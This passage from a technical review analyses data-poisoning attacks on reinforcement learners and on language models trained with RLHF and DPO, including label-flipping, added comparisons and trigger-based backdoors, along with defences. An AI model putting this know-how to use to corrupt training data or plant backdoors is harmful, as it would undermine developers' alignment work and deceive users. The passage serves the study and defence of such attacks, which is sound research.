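With κ = 20, the value used in the experiments, a requested margin of 1 produces an actual margin of 0.95. A requested margin of 0.01 produces an actual margin of −0.015, so staying remains the better action and the attack fails. The shortfall disappears as κ grows, and the paper recommends raising κ during training.

An attacker who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't correctly penalise violations of the constraint as well by using a single observed next state. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. If the attacker's estimate of the average is 0.5, the true error is zero. But each observation differs from the estimate by 0.5, so the average squared error appears to be 0.25. To remove this bias, the attacker would need two independent next states for the same state and action, and an ordinary training run supplies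 only one. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues avoid it with a bi-level programme. The upper level chooses the Q-values, and the lower level finds the reward changes that satisfy the constraint:

Δ(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) − R(s, a) − γ · E[Q̄(s′, π†(s′))].

The lower level here only converts Q-values into rewards; it is not the victim's learning problem. It has an explicit solution, so its derivatives can be computed without inverting a matrix. A neural network keeps a running estimate of Δ, which replaces the second sample.

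The researchers used the method to create backdoors, so the target policy behaves badly when a trigger is present and normally otherwise. They tested it five times on each of three tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), making a one-legged robot move forward (Hopper), and making a two-legged robot move forward (Walker2D). The table gives the change in the victim's return relative to normal training.

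| Task | ε | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.25 | −6.7% | −85.0% |
| Hopper | 0.5 | −2.2% | −82.3% |
| Walker2D | 0.25 | −4.6% | −71.3% |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | −25.6% | −84.9% |
| CartPole | 0.01 | −1.7% | −4.7% |
| CartPole | 4 | −0.6% | −70.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the Hopper result for ε = 0.5 and the Walker2D result for ε = 0.25. An attacker would have to find a suitable ε for each task. The weak effect in CartPole at ε = 0.01 is consistent with the shortfall calculated above, although noise in the victim's learning could also explain it.

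In a separate CartPole comparison, the optimised attack changed rewards less than three simpler attacks did. The total change, by the paper's measure, was 1.58 for the optimised attack and 1.75, 1.99 and 3.97 for the others. All four attacks reduced the return to 16 or less with the trigger, compared with about 500 without it. The first CartPole results look surprisingly weak by comparison, since the lowest return there was 136.

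None of these tests required the victim to learn complicated behaviour. Zhang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that failing to balance is relatively easy to induce, and that redirecting an agent to another task would be a better test. The penalty also compares the target action with every alternative. The researchers divided each dimension of the robots' actions into 8 levels, so Walker2D, with six dimensions, has 262,144 possible actions.

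*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* had earlier used the same bi-level approach for an attacker who can alter next states as well as rewards. With probability δ(s, a), the attacker replaces the observed next state with a random one from the set that could have followed. The victim therefore learns from the transition probabilities

P̄(s′ | s, a) = (1 − δ) · P(s′ | s, a) + δ / |S′(s, a)|,

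where S′(s, a) is the set of reachable next states. The attacker must know this set but not the probabilities. There is only one adjustable number per state and action, so this attacker has much less control over transitions than Rakhsha and colleagues assume. If an action has only one possible outcome, the attacker can change nothing but the reward.

The attack updates its rewards, Q-values and replacement probabilities by stochastic gradient descent, estimating each gradient from the latest observations. The only test, repeated five times, used a Q-learning victim in a small maze. The attacker wanted the victim to take a route through penalised squares and sought a Q-value lead of 1 for it. The victim learned the route, with a lead of 1.0 where that route diverges from the normal one.

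The experiment made the attacker's task easier because the environment supplied one transition for every state and action at every iteration. A real online learner gradually stops trying actions that seem bad, so the attacker gets little data about them. The paper does not establish whether the algorithm always converges.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker can also treat the victim's entire learning process as an environment and learn to control it. *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes such an attacker as an agent in its own MDP. The state is the victim's current policy together with the changes made so far, and an action is a further change to the victim's environment. The victim then trains for a while, and its updated policy becomes part of the attacker's next state. The attacker learns by trial and error how the victim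 reacts, so it does not need the derivative of the victim's response.

At each step, the attacker incurs a cost that compares the victim's actual behaviour in the changed environment with the target behaviour in the original one. The cost is a KL divergence that splits into two parts:

cost = E[ KL(Tᵢ ‖ T₀) + KL(πᵢ ‖ π†) ].

Here Tᵢ and πᵢ are the current transition probabilities and victim policy, and T₀ is the original set of transition probabilities. The first part measures the change to the environment and the second measures how far the victim is from the target policy. Both have the same weight, so a small change that nearly works can have a lower total than a large one that works completely. The average covers only the states and actions that the victim encounters, so changes elsewhere add nothing to the total.

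The method therefore lacks the hard constraint of the original programme. Each training episode also ends as soon as the victim chooses the target action in every state that matters to the attacker. The target policy need not be a best response at that point, so a victim that kept training might abandon it.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack in two small grid worlds, where the attacker changes the height of the terrain, which changes the probability that a move succeeds. In the first, the victim chose the target action in 95% of the relevant states by the end of training. Two versions of the adaptive reward attack by Zhang, Ma and colleagues reached 85% and 40%. Changes in terrain and changes in reward have no common scale, so these figures don't show which attack needs the smaller change.

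The attacker can train on a proxy learner whose algorithm it knows, then attack a victim that uses a different one. Xu and colleagues argue that this should work because the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm mainly affects how quickly the victim finds it. Their attackers trained on three kinds of proxy, and each reached a success rate above 80% against victims that used the other algorithms. Proxies that explored more produced better attackers. However, the attacker still needed the environment's transition probabilities to calculate its costs.

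Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, remove that requirement. A neural network condenses the victim's recorded movements into a short list of numbers, z, from which two other networks try to predict the victim's next action and the environment's next state. Another list, z*, summarises examples of the target behaviour. The cost becomes

(1 − ω) · (1 − cos(z, z*)) + ω · ‖e − e₀‖ / ‖e_limit − e₀‖,

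where cos is the cosine similarity, e describes the changed environment, e₀ the original one and e_limit the largest change allowed. The weight ω balances success against the size of the change.

In the grid world, raising ω from 0 to 0.5 reduced the change needed for complete success by a quarter, from 21.6 to 16.1. It also made the attack harder to learn, with training taking about 300 episodes at ω = 0.1 and 800 at ω = 0.5. Each episode includes a fresh round of victim training, so training one attacker took about 23 hours on a graphics processor. Using it against a victim then took 30 seconds.

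The second test used LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. The attacker's goal was to make the craft hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps by controlling the wind, which it could change once every 80 episodes of the victim's training. Victims that used DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, adopted the target behaviour within two changes, and victims that used PPO within three. Victims that used a simpler, slower-learning algorithm took about ten.

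The researchers counted an attack as successful if the similarity between z and z*, which the attacker had learned to increase, exceeded 90%. An attacker could in principle score well by exploiting a weakness in the network that produces the summaries. In plots of 500 trajectories of each kind, the poisoned and target behaviour largely overlapped, but the plots used the same summaries. Counting how often the craft hovered for 1,000 steps would have measured success more directly.

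*Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, 2022), a summary of doctoral work on both attacks, states the further assumption that the victim is unaware of the attack and keeps training normally. An attacker that has learned how one kind of victim reacts may do badly against one that reacts differently.

### What the attacker needs instead of a model

None of these attackers needs a complete table of rewards and transition probabilities for its calculations except that of Xu, Wang and colleagues, which needs the transitions. The others rely on different kinds of access:

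| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | The peer's policy | A simulator for both agents, the victim's rewards |
| *Stealthy World Model Manipulation* | Recorded next states | The victim's network and training method, a clean copy of the environment |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | Recorded rewards | Access to the victim's training data, a normally trained policy |
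| *Online Poisoning Attack* | Rewards and next states | Control of the data stream, the set of reachable next states |
| Xu and colleagues (2021) | The terrain | Transition probabilities, a proxy victim to train repeatedly |
| Xu, Qu and Rabinovich | The terrain or the wind | Observed behaviour, examples of the target behaviour, a proxy victim |

Some of these requirements are harder to meet than others. A company's published simulator might be enough for alternating policy updates, but the main form of the world-model attack requires the victim's exact network weights. In a preliminary test of the world-model attack, the attacker used a substitute network instead.

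None of the six papers proves that its attack will succeed or come close to the minimum cost. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues do guarantee a near-minimum cost for a black-box attacker in linear environments, but only under strong conditions. Conservative policy search can also miss a possible attack, but it calculates the exact margin of any attack it finds. Without a model, an attacker has to estimate that margin by training more victims and seeing what they learn.

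## Does the formulation carry over to models trained on human preferences?

Every victim discussed so far learns from numerical rewards. Developers of language models often have no such numbers, so they train on human judgements of which of two responses is better. The attacker's problem is still bi-level, but the attack cost is now measured in comparisons, and the lower level contains the victim's whole training procedure.

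### Learning from comparisons

The standard model of these judgements is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, a person prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give each response a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives the better one 90%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. The developer first fits a reward model, choosing the rewards that make the recorded preferences most likely. The developer then trains a policy π to maximise

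E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The weight β penalises departures from it. The best policy has an explicit form: π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preferences, without training a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β · log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels when two responses are compared. DPO uses this expression as the reward in the Bradley-Terry model.

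Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B to one prompt, and 80 prefer A. The reference policy picks each response half the time. Both methods then fit a reward gap of ln(80/20) = 1.39, and with β = 1 the trained policy picks A 80% of the time. With β = 0, which is possible only in RLHF, the trained policy always picks A.

### Adding comparisons

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues study an attacker who adds comparisons to a clean data set D₀. The attacker's programme is to

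minimise |D|, subject to ‖π† − L(D₀ ∪ D)‖₁ ≤ η,

where |D| is the number of added comparisons, L is the learner's training procedure and η is the permitted distance from the target policy π†. Rewards are linear in a list of features, r = ω · φ(x, y), and DPO policies are log-linear, which means that π(y | x) is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)). Feature vectors have length at most 1. For a language model, this amounts to freezing everything except the last layer.

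In the example, an attacker who wants the learner with β = 0 to pick B every time must add 61 comparisons that favour B, which raises B's wins from 20 to 81 against 80 losses. If β = 1 and the target is to pick B 90% of the time, B must win 90% of all comparisons, which takes 700 added comparisons. Doubling the clean data roughly doubles the number of additions needed in both cases.

The attacker in the paper can also choose which responses to compare. Let z be the difference between the features of the preferred response and those of the other one, and let u = ω · z be the reward gap at the parameters the attacker wants. The comparison then pulls the learner towards ω with a strength of

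u / (1 + e^u).

The comparison has little leverage when u is small, and when u is large the reward model already fits the comparison, so training on it changes the model little. The pull is greatest at u = 1.28, where it is 0.278.

These pulls must balance the penalty of (λ/2) · ‖ω‖² that the learner applies to keep its parameters small. Without clean data, the attacker therefore needs λ · ‖ω‖²/0.278 comparisons, rounded up, which is 15 for λ = 1 and a parameter vector of length 2. The attacker must also overcome the pull of any clean data that favour another policy.

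### Which parameters count as success

For RLHF with β = 0, the learner learns the best policy for its reward model, so the target policy has to be deterministic. The neighbour-policy lemma reduces the alternative policies to a finite list. Returns are linear in the reward parameters ω, so each neighbour rules out the values of ω on one side of a flat boundary, leaving a polytope, a region with flat sides.

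Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so the attacker can make the margin in these inequalities arbitrarily small. Without clean data, one comparison is then enough if its feature difference points in the right direction. A learner that stops before reaching the optimum would require a wider margin and possibly more comparisons.

With β above 0, the learned policy is stochastic, so a finite list of deterministic alternatives no longer covers the possibilities. The attack's success now depends on the exponential formula for π. In the example with β = 1, a target of 90% for B and a tolerance of η = 0.1 require a reward gap between 1.73 and 2.94. A larger gap overshoots the target, whereas with β = 0 it would do no harm. When many prompts share the same features, these conditions produce a region with curved boundaries.

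DPO has no reward parameters, so the attacker targets the policy parameters θ directly. Nika and colleagues replace the condition on the policy with the requirement that θ lie in a ball around the target parameters θ†. They get an upper bound on the number of comparisons the attacker needs from a ball small enough to contain only successful outcomes, and a lower bound from one large enough to contain all of them.

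The upper bounds depend on the following quantities:

| Learner | Quantities in the upper bound, besides the size of the clean data set |
|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 0 | The numbers of states and actions, the margin, how clearly the target policy's features differ from its neighbours' |
| RLHF, β > 0 | β, the KL divergence between the target and reference policies, how varied the clean comparisons are |
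| DPO | β, the distance from the parameters learned on clean data to the target, the lengths of the target and reference parameter vectors |

All three bounds grow linearly with the amount of clean data. Each gives a number of comparisons that is sufficient for the attack, which may be more than the attacker needs. For example, the attacker needs none if the clean data already lead to the target policy.

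### Is DPO harder to attack than RLHF?

For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Leaving out rounding, the attacker must add at least

λ · (d − R)² / 0.278 − n

comparisons, where d is the distance between the target and reference parameters, R is the radius of the larger ball and n is the number of clean comparisons. The first term comes from the same balance of pulls and penalty. The bound subtracts n because every clean comparison might happen to support the target.

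Dividing this lower bound by an upper bound for RLHF gives a minimum ratio between the two attack costs. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference policy. The comparison is vacuous when n is at least as large as the first term, because the lower bound is then zero or negative.

They don't consider this restrictive, since targets in practice often differ greatly from the reference policy. But preference data sets are large. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF set has 160,800 comparisons. With λ = 1, the bound is uninformative for this set unless d − R exceeds 212, a distance large enough to shift the log-odds between two responses by more than 400. The condition would be easier to meet if the developer raised λ in line with the amount of data.

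The conclusion also depends on what λ means for each learner. Suppose RLHF and DPO use the same features. The substitution ω = β(θ − θ_ref) then turns DPO with penalty λ into RLHF with penalty λ/β². At β = 1 the two learners are identical, so neither can be more robust. Without clean data, the minimum ratio works out as (d − R)²/(β²d²), which for R = 0.5 gives:

| Distance d | Minimum ratio at β = 1 | Minimum ratio at β = 0.5 |
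|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3.61 |
| Limit | 1 | 4 |

The ratio rises with distance but levels off at 1/β². In this case, DPO's advantage comes from a stronger penalty, which a developer using RLHF could match by raising λ. The equivalence does not hold if the reward model and the policy use different features.

### Flipping labels

An annotator may be able to misreport preferences but not to add comparisons. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, ask how few recorded preferences an attacker must flip to bring a log-linear DPO learner close to a target policy. In offline RLHF, the developer collects all comparisons before training. In the example with the 90% target, the attacker needs 70 flips instead of 700 additions, because each flip also removes a preference for A.

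Yang and colleagues contrast flipping comparisons with adding new ones, and say that the number added must be proportional to the size of the original data set. That is true in the example, but in Nika and colleagues' general results only the upper bounds grow in proportion to the data set's size.

The analysis relies on a property of the DPO loss. Let p be the probability that the current policy implies for a recorded preference. The comparison moves the parameters towards that preference with weight 1 − p. After a flip, it moves them in the opposite direction with weight p. The two weights always sum to 1, so a flip changes the gradient of the loss by β times the feature difference, whatever the current policy is.

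This removes the inner training problem. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the target parameters, and vᵢ the shift from flipping comparison i. The learner ends up exactly at the target if

Σ vᵢ = −g,

where the sum runs over the flipped comparisons. The equation is sufficient because the loss, with its penalty, is strongly convex and has only one point where the gradient is zero. If the two sides differ by a small amount e, the learned parameters lie within e/m of the target, where m measures the curvature of the loss.

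Finding a subset of vectors with a given sum is NP-hard in general, and for many targets no such subset exists. Yang and colleagues give three tests that can rule out an attack with K flips. The simplest checks whether K is at least ‖g‖/(2β), since no flip shifts the gradient by more than 2β. The second uses the spectral norm of the matrix of shifts, which limits how far any combination of flips can move the gradient. The third uses the length of the longest shift and how similar the shifts' directions are, since shifts in different directions add up to less.

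In the example, ignoring the penalty λ, g has length 70. The three tests rule out attacks with up to 34, 48 and 69 flips respectively, and the smallest successful attack needs 70. The third test is exact here because every comparison is between the same two responses. A data set that passes none of the tests may still be safe, since the tests are sufficient but not necessary conditions.

Yang and colleagues propose a lattice method and a greedy method for finding the flips. The lattice method searches over whole-number combinations of shifts, with a weight M that discourages large coefficients. One guarantee requires M to be large enough that no comparison counts as flipped twice, and another requires it to be small enough that the method doesn't return too few flips. In a test with 20 artificial comparisons, the lower limit on M was 1.69 and the upper limit was 0.68, so no weight satisfied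 both guarantees. The method still found nearly all the correct flips at small weights.

The greedy method selects one comparison at a time. In a test with 200 artificial comparisons, its guarantee covered attacks of up to three flips. Its accuracy was perfect for those attacks and declined gradually with more flips.

The tests on real data used the Stanford Human Preferences data set. The researchers flipped seven of 50 comparisons, used the resulting policy as the target, and tested whether each method could find the flips. Both found all seven. The retrained policy was at a distance of 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the clean policy. The researchers also tested the greedy method on 401 comparisons with ten hidden flips, and it did better when the comparisons had less similar features.

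These tests show that the methods can recover a solution known to exist, but an attacker would start from a desired behaviour and might find that no set of flips produces it.

### How much of the theory survives in a language model

The theory of added comparisons assumes that the attacker knows the environment fully and can find two responses with any feature difference. The second assumption strongly affects how many comparisons the attacker needs. In the example, 60 added comparisons with a feature difference of 1 produce a tie. Only 30 are needed with a difference of 2, the largest possible for two feature vectors of length 1. If the difference could be 60, a single comparison would cancel the clean data. Against a language model, the attacker would need to know the victim's internal features and find actual text that produces the desired difference.

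Training the whole network means the features are no longer fixed either. Yang and colleagues show that flipping a preference label still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that this amount now depends on the current parameters. An attacker can still choose flips that make the gradient zero at the target parameters, but the loss is no longer convex, so training may end elsewhere. In RLHF, the flips also affect the policy only indirectly, through the reward model and a second stage of training.

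Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, apply a related theory to full language models. They let the attacker change the probability of each label continuously, as if many annotators judged every pair and the attacker controlled some of them. This makes the minimum-cost problem convex, unlike the version in which each label is either flipped or left unchanged. A reward model with k fixed features depends on the labels only through k weighted sums. When there are many more comparisons than features, many sets of labels therefore produce the same model, and the attacker can choose the set with the lowest cost.

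If the features can change during training, several reward models may fit the labels equally well. Kusaka and colleagues then treat ties optimistically, counting an attack as successful if the target is one of these models. This gives a lower bound on the attack cost, which is useful to a defender, but an attack at that cost is not guaranteed to succeed.

In their experiments, an existing attack flipped 5% of the labels to make models write longer responses. Kusaka and colleagues used their method to reduce the number of flips, then trained the entire model with DPO. The results on HH-RLHF were:

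| Model | Reduction in flips | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

With fixed features and continuous labels, the reduced attack would have had the same effect as the original. In practice it was less effective on all three models, and only about half as effective on Phi-3.5-mini. On a data set less than half the size, the reduction was only 8–13%, and on one with fewer comparisons than features there was none. The theory predicts this pattern, even though its assumptions don't hold exactly. But the experiment tests a general tendency to write at greater length, and doesn't measure how close a model came to a complete target policy.

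A model can also learn the poisoned preferences without adopting the behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment that poisoned 10% of the comparisons used for DPO. Afterwards, a Pythia model preferred the attacker's response in 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. On new prompts, however, the attack succeeded in only 30% of cases for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

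A possible explanation is that DPO trains only the relative probability of two responses. The attacker's response can become much more likely than the other while both remain rare. The ratio determines the policy in the example, where only two responses are possible, but not in a language model, which can produce countless responses that appear in no comparison.

Susceptibility also varies between models in ways that the theory doesn't explain. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF so that models would mention a chosen name when a trigger was present. Across 22 models, the average increase in mentions ranged from under 1 to about 82 percentage points. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the increase was 31 points at 7 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion.

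The role of clean data is harder to settle. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. In supervised fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In the example, the attacker needs more additions as the clean data grows, because the clean comparisons favour the opposite behaviour. Ordinary text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to counteract the backdoor. In the linear theory, clean data with no effect in the relevant direction would not increase the number of additions needed either.

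*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a result that this explanation does not cover. In its fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned behaviour was answering in German. The model Gemma-3-4b-it never did this after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone, but in one run it did so 92% of the time after training on 2,500 poisoned and 97,500 clean examples. Adding still more clean data could lower the rate again. Neither this work nor that of Souly and colleagues involved preference training, so it is not known whether clean comparisons can strengthen an attack on RLHF or DPO.

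## Which assumptions does the attacker rely on, and how can a victim use them in defence?

The original bi-level programme, like the linear theory of preference attacks, depends on assumptions. If one of them fails, the attack can miss its target, and a victim can sometimes deliberately make one fail.

### A competent and trusting victim

A wide enough margin allows the attack to work on a victim that learns imperfectly. In the one-shot game with r = 0.7, a victim that tolerates a shortfall of 0.15 may keep playing action a despite an attack with a margin of 0.1, in which case the attacker incurs a cost of 0.8 without changing the victim's behaviour. A margin of 0.25 would prevent this, but no attack achieves it.

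The attacker assumes that the victim learns competently and that it trusts the return it observes enough to maximise it. A competent victim can defend itself by no longer maximising that return. Learning badly is a poor defence, because the victim then also does badly when nobody attacks.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker also relies on having the correct parameter values. For example, if the true value of r is 0.55, the same peer policy leaves no-op worth less than action a, so the victim keeps playing a.

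Some attackers can learn what they need. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes what it calls the first black-box reward attack on victims that learn from a fixed data set. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) show that an attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best attack on an unchanging policy, with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the policy. This result doesn't cover a victim that is still learning, because its policy changes in response to the attack. In some environments, such as those that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe, the structure rules out a low-cost attack even when the attacker has full knowledge.

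### Small changes can still look suspicious

The attacker uses the attack cost as a proxy for the risk of detection, but a small change can leave an obvious pattern. Suppose a victim chooses once among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0.7, and the attacker wants the third to be best by at least 0.1. The attack with the smallest Euclidean cost changes the rewards to 0.85, 0.85 and 0.95. The first two rewards are now equal because the attack lowers each only as far as the 0.1 margin requires. A defender who rarely sees exact ties in clean data might notice this. A slightly larger attack with uneven margins would avoid the tie.

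McMahan and colleagues replace the norm with a list of manipulations the attacker can make in each situation without arousing suspicion, such as swapping an image for a similar-looking one. The list describes a detector more directly than the norm does, but someone has to know which manipulations belong on it.

### One fixed, deterministic target

An attacker who fixes a single target policy may tamper with training more than necessary, since another policy might serve nearly as well. Allowing a set of acceptable policies makes the attacker's problem harder to solve, as the NP-hardness result for policies that avoid certain actions shows.

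The target usually has to be deterministic because a single agent never strictly needs to randomise. If a mixture of two actions is optimal, each action is also optimal alone, so no reward function can make the mixture better than both by a positive margin. RLHF with β above 0 and games between several learners are exceptions.

### Several victims

When several victims learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The natural replacement for a best response is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no learner gains by deviating alone. But a game can have several equilibria, so the attacker must consider which one the victims will reach.

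Suppose two victims each earn 1 if they choose the same action, a or b, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants both to play a. That is already an equilibrium, but so is playing b together. The attacker has three options:

| What the attacker ensures | Total change in rewards | What the victims must do |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a together is an equilibrium | 0 | Happen to settle on it |
| Playing a together is the only equilibrium | Just over 1 | Reach an equilibrium |
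| Action a is better by ι whatever the other victim does | 2(1 + ι) | Avoid actions that are always worse |

In the second option, the attacker changes only one victim's rewards, so that that victim always prefers a. The other victim then does best by choosing a too.

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take the third option, a dominant-strategy equilibrium. Their attacker changes the rewards in a shared data set without knowing the victims' learning algorithms. It assumes only that each victim solves some game that is plausible given the data. The target action's lowest plausible Q-value must therefore exceed every alternative's highest plausible Q-value by a margin ι. If the attacker minimises the total change to the rewards, it can solve the problem as a linear program.

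Attacking each victim separately can mean altering rewards more than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, each player's first action earns 3 if the other player chooses their own first action and 1 otherwise. The second action earns 2 or 0 under the same conditions. The first action is always better by 1, so an attacker who wants both to play it has nothing to change. But suppose the data contain 10 records of each matching pair of actions and 90 of each mismatched pair. A learner that ignores the other player then calculates an average of 1.2 for the first action and 1.8 for the second, so a single-agent attack would have to alter rewards to make the first action look better.

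The method needs data on every joint action in every state. If one is missing, some learners exist that no attack can control. Wu and colleagues prove that an attack exists if

ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1) · w,

where rewards lie between −b and b, an episode has H steps, and w is the victims' uncertainty about any average reward. For two players with two actions each, ten states, ten steps, b = 1 and ι = 0.1, the paper's formula for w at 95% confidence guarantees an attack once the data contain about 1,200 records of every joint action in every state at every step. Scarce data make cautious learners harder to attack, although such learners also know less about the game.

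For some data sets, the minimum attack cost grows exponentially with the number of players, but so does the amount of data, because it must cover every combination of actions. In the paper's worst case, the cost per recorded reward doesn't depend on the number of players.

A unique Nash equilibrium is less demanding. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) considers two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a deterministic equilibrium is unique exactly when each player would lose by deviating from it. This equivalence fails in the matching game above, which is not zero-sum and has two such equilibria. The attack succeeds if every game the victims might infer from the data has the target as its only equilibrium. This condition has the same form as the constraint Opt_ε(x) ⊆ Π†(x), and the attacker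 can again use a linear program. The method no longer needs data on every joint action.

Stochastic targets are also possible in zero-sum games. In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023), a third party can change the game's rewards directly. In a one-step game, the target can be the unique equilibrium only if both players mix the same number of actions. If one player mixed two actions while the other always played one, the first could shift its probabilities slightly without giving the other a reason to change, so there would be many equilibria. When the numbers are equal, the third party can always succeed, as long as the value it wants for the game lies strictly between the lowest and highest possible rewards. According to the paper, players used to mixed equilibria may become suspicious if a modified game has a deterministic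 one, which is a further reason for an attacker to want a stochastic target.

### Working backwards from poisoned rewards

An attacker who minimises cost is predictable. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use this to design a defence for a victim that sees only the poisoned rewards R̂ and knows the transitions. Other defences assume that the attacker can corrupt only a limited number of episodes. This one sets no such limit, but assumes that the attacker found the attack with the smallest Euclidean cost. The victim solves

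max_π min_R ρ_R(π), subject to R̂ = Attack(R, π†, ε),

where ρ_R(π) is the return of π under the rewards R. The inner minimum runs over every original reward function that the attacker could have turned into R̂. The victim can identify the target policy π† because it is the best policy under R̂.

The original rewards must have the form

R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) · (ψ_(s,a) − ψ†), with every α(s, a) ≥ 0.

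Here ψ† is the share of time that the target policy spends on each state-action pair, and ψ_(s,a) is the corresponding share for the neighbour that plays a in state s. The sum includes only neighbours that trail the target policy by exactly ε. The attacker had no need to push down a neighbour that trails by more. The victim can't tell how far the attacker pushed down the neighbours in the sum, so each α can be arbitrarily large.

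The earlier reward attack on the one-shot game changed the reward for a from 1 to 0.8 and the reward for no-op from 0.7 to 0.9, and left the reward for b at 0. After the attack, only a has a reward exactly 0.1 below that of no-op, so the victim knows that the original rewards for a and no-op were 0.8 + α and 0.9 − α for some α.

| α | Return from no-op | Return from a | Return from playing each half the time |
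|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 (the actual attack) | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 0.85 |

An agent that always plays no-op has no guaranteed minimum return. Playing a and no-op equally often guarantees a return of 0.85, the highest that any policy can guarantee. More generally, when actions don't affect transitions, the defence plays the target action and all actions tied for second place equally often in each state.

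In larger environments, a policy's true return could be arbitrarily low if the way it spends its time overlaps more with the target policy than with at least one of the tied neighbours. For every other policy, the worst case is its return under R̂. The defence is therefore a linear program that finds the policy with the highest return under R̂ among these other policies. That policy's true return is never lower than its return under R̂, so the victim can calculate a guaranteed minimum without knowing the original rewards.

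In the example, the defence halves the victim's loss from 0.3 to 0.15. Always playing action a would have removed the loss, but when many actions tie, the victim can't tell which one was best before the attack. Banihashem and colleagues prove that no defence is guaranteed to cut the loss by much more than half in every environment. Their upper bound on the loss holds only if actions have a limited effect on which states the victim visits. Without this condition, the defence can lose more than the target policy would, although the guaranteed minimum still holds.

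On the four-state chain of Rakhsha and colleagues, the target policy had a true return of −0.42, the defence policy 0.03 and the optimal policy 0.34. (The caption swaps the target policy's true and poisoned returns.) Computing the defence took less than two seconds for a chain of 100 states, although McMahan and colleagues describe it as impossible to compute efficiently. Their more serious objection is that a victim is unlikely to know the attacker's exact algorithm.

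### When the victim is wrong about the attacker

The victim doesn't need to know ε exactly. If the attacker changed anything, the smallest lead of the target policy under R̂ equals ε, so the victim can calculate it from R̂. But the victim can't easily tell whether an attack took place, since clean rewards also have a smallest lead. Banihashem and colleagues therefore have the victim set a threshold and use the defence only if the smallest lead is at or below it.

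A threshold that is too low gives no protection. If the victim in the example sets it at 0.05, it takes the lead of 0.1 as genuine and plays no-op. With no upper limit on the threshold, the victim hedges even when nobody has attacked. Under the clean rewards of 1 and 0.7, it would again play a and no-op equally often, and earn an average of 0.85 instead of 1.

An attacker who knows the threshold can defeat the defence by choosing a margin just above it. With a threshold of 0.2, this raises the Euclidean cost of the attack from 0.28 to 0.35.

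An attacker who doesn't minimise cost can do more harm. Suppose the attacker changes the rewards for a, b and no-op to 0.79, 0.8 and 0.9. Now b is the only action that trails no-op by exactly 0.1, so the victim plays b and no-op equally often. It expects at least 0.85 but earns 0.35, half of what it would have earned without the defence. This attack has about three times the Euclidean cost of the original one. Banihashem and colleagues do not study attackers who anticipate the defence, leaving them for future work.

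Random noise causes a milder version of this problem by breaking the exact ties. In the experiments, noise added after the attack hurt the defence more than noise added before it. Raising the threshold for treating leads as tied from a difference of 0.0001 to 0.1 helped when there was noise but could lower the return when there was none.

### A victim that moves first

McMahan and colleagues reverse the order of moves in the bi-level programme. Their victim commits to a policy π, and the attacker then chooses the attack ν that best serves the attacker's own goal. The victim solves

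max_π min_(ν ∈ BR(π)) V(π, ν),

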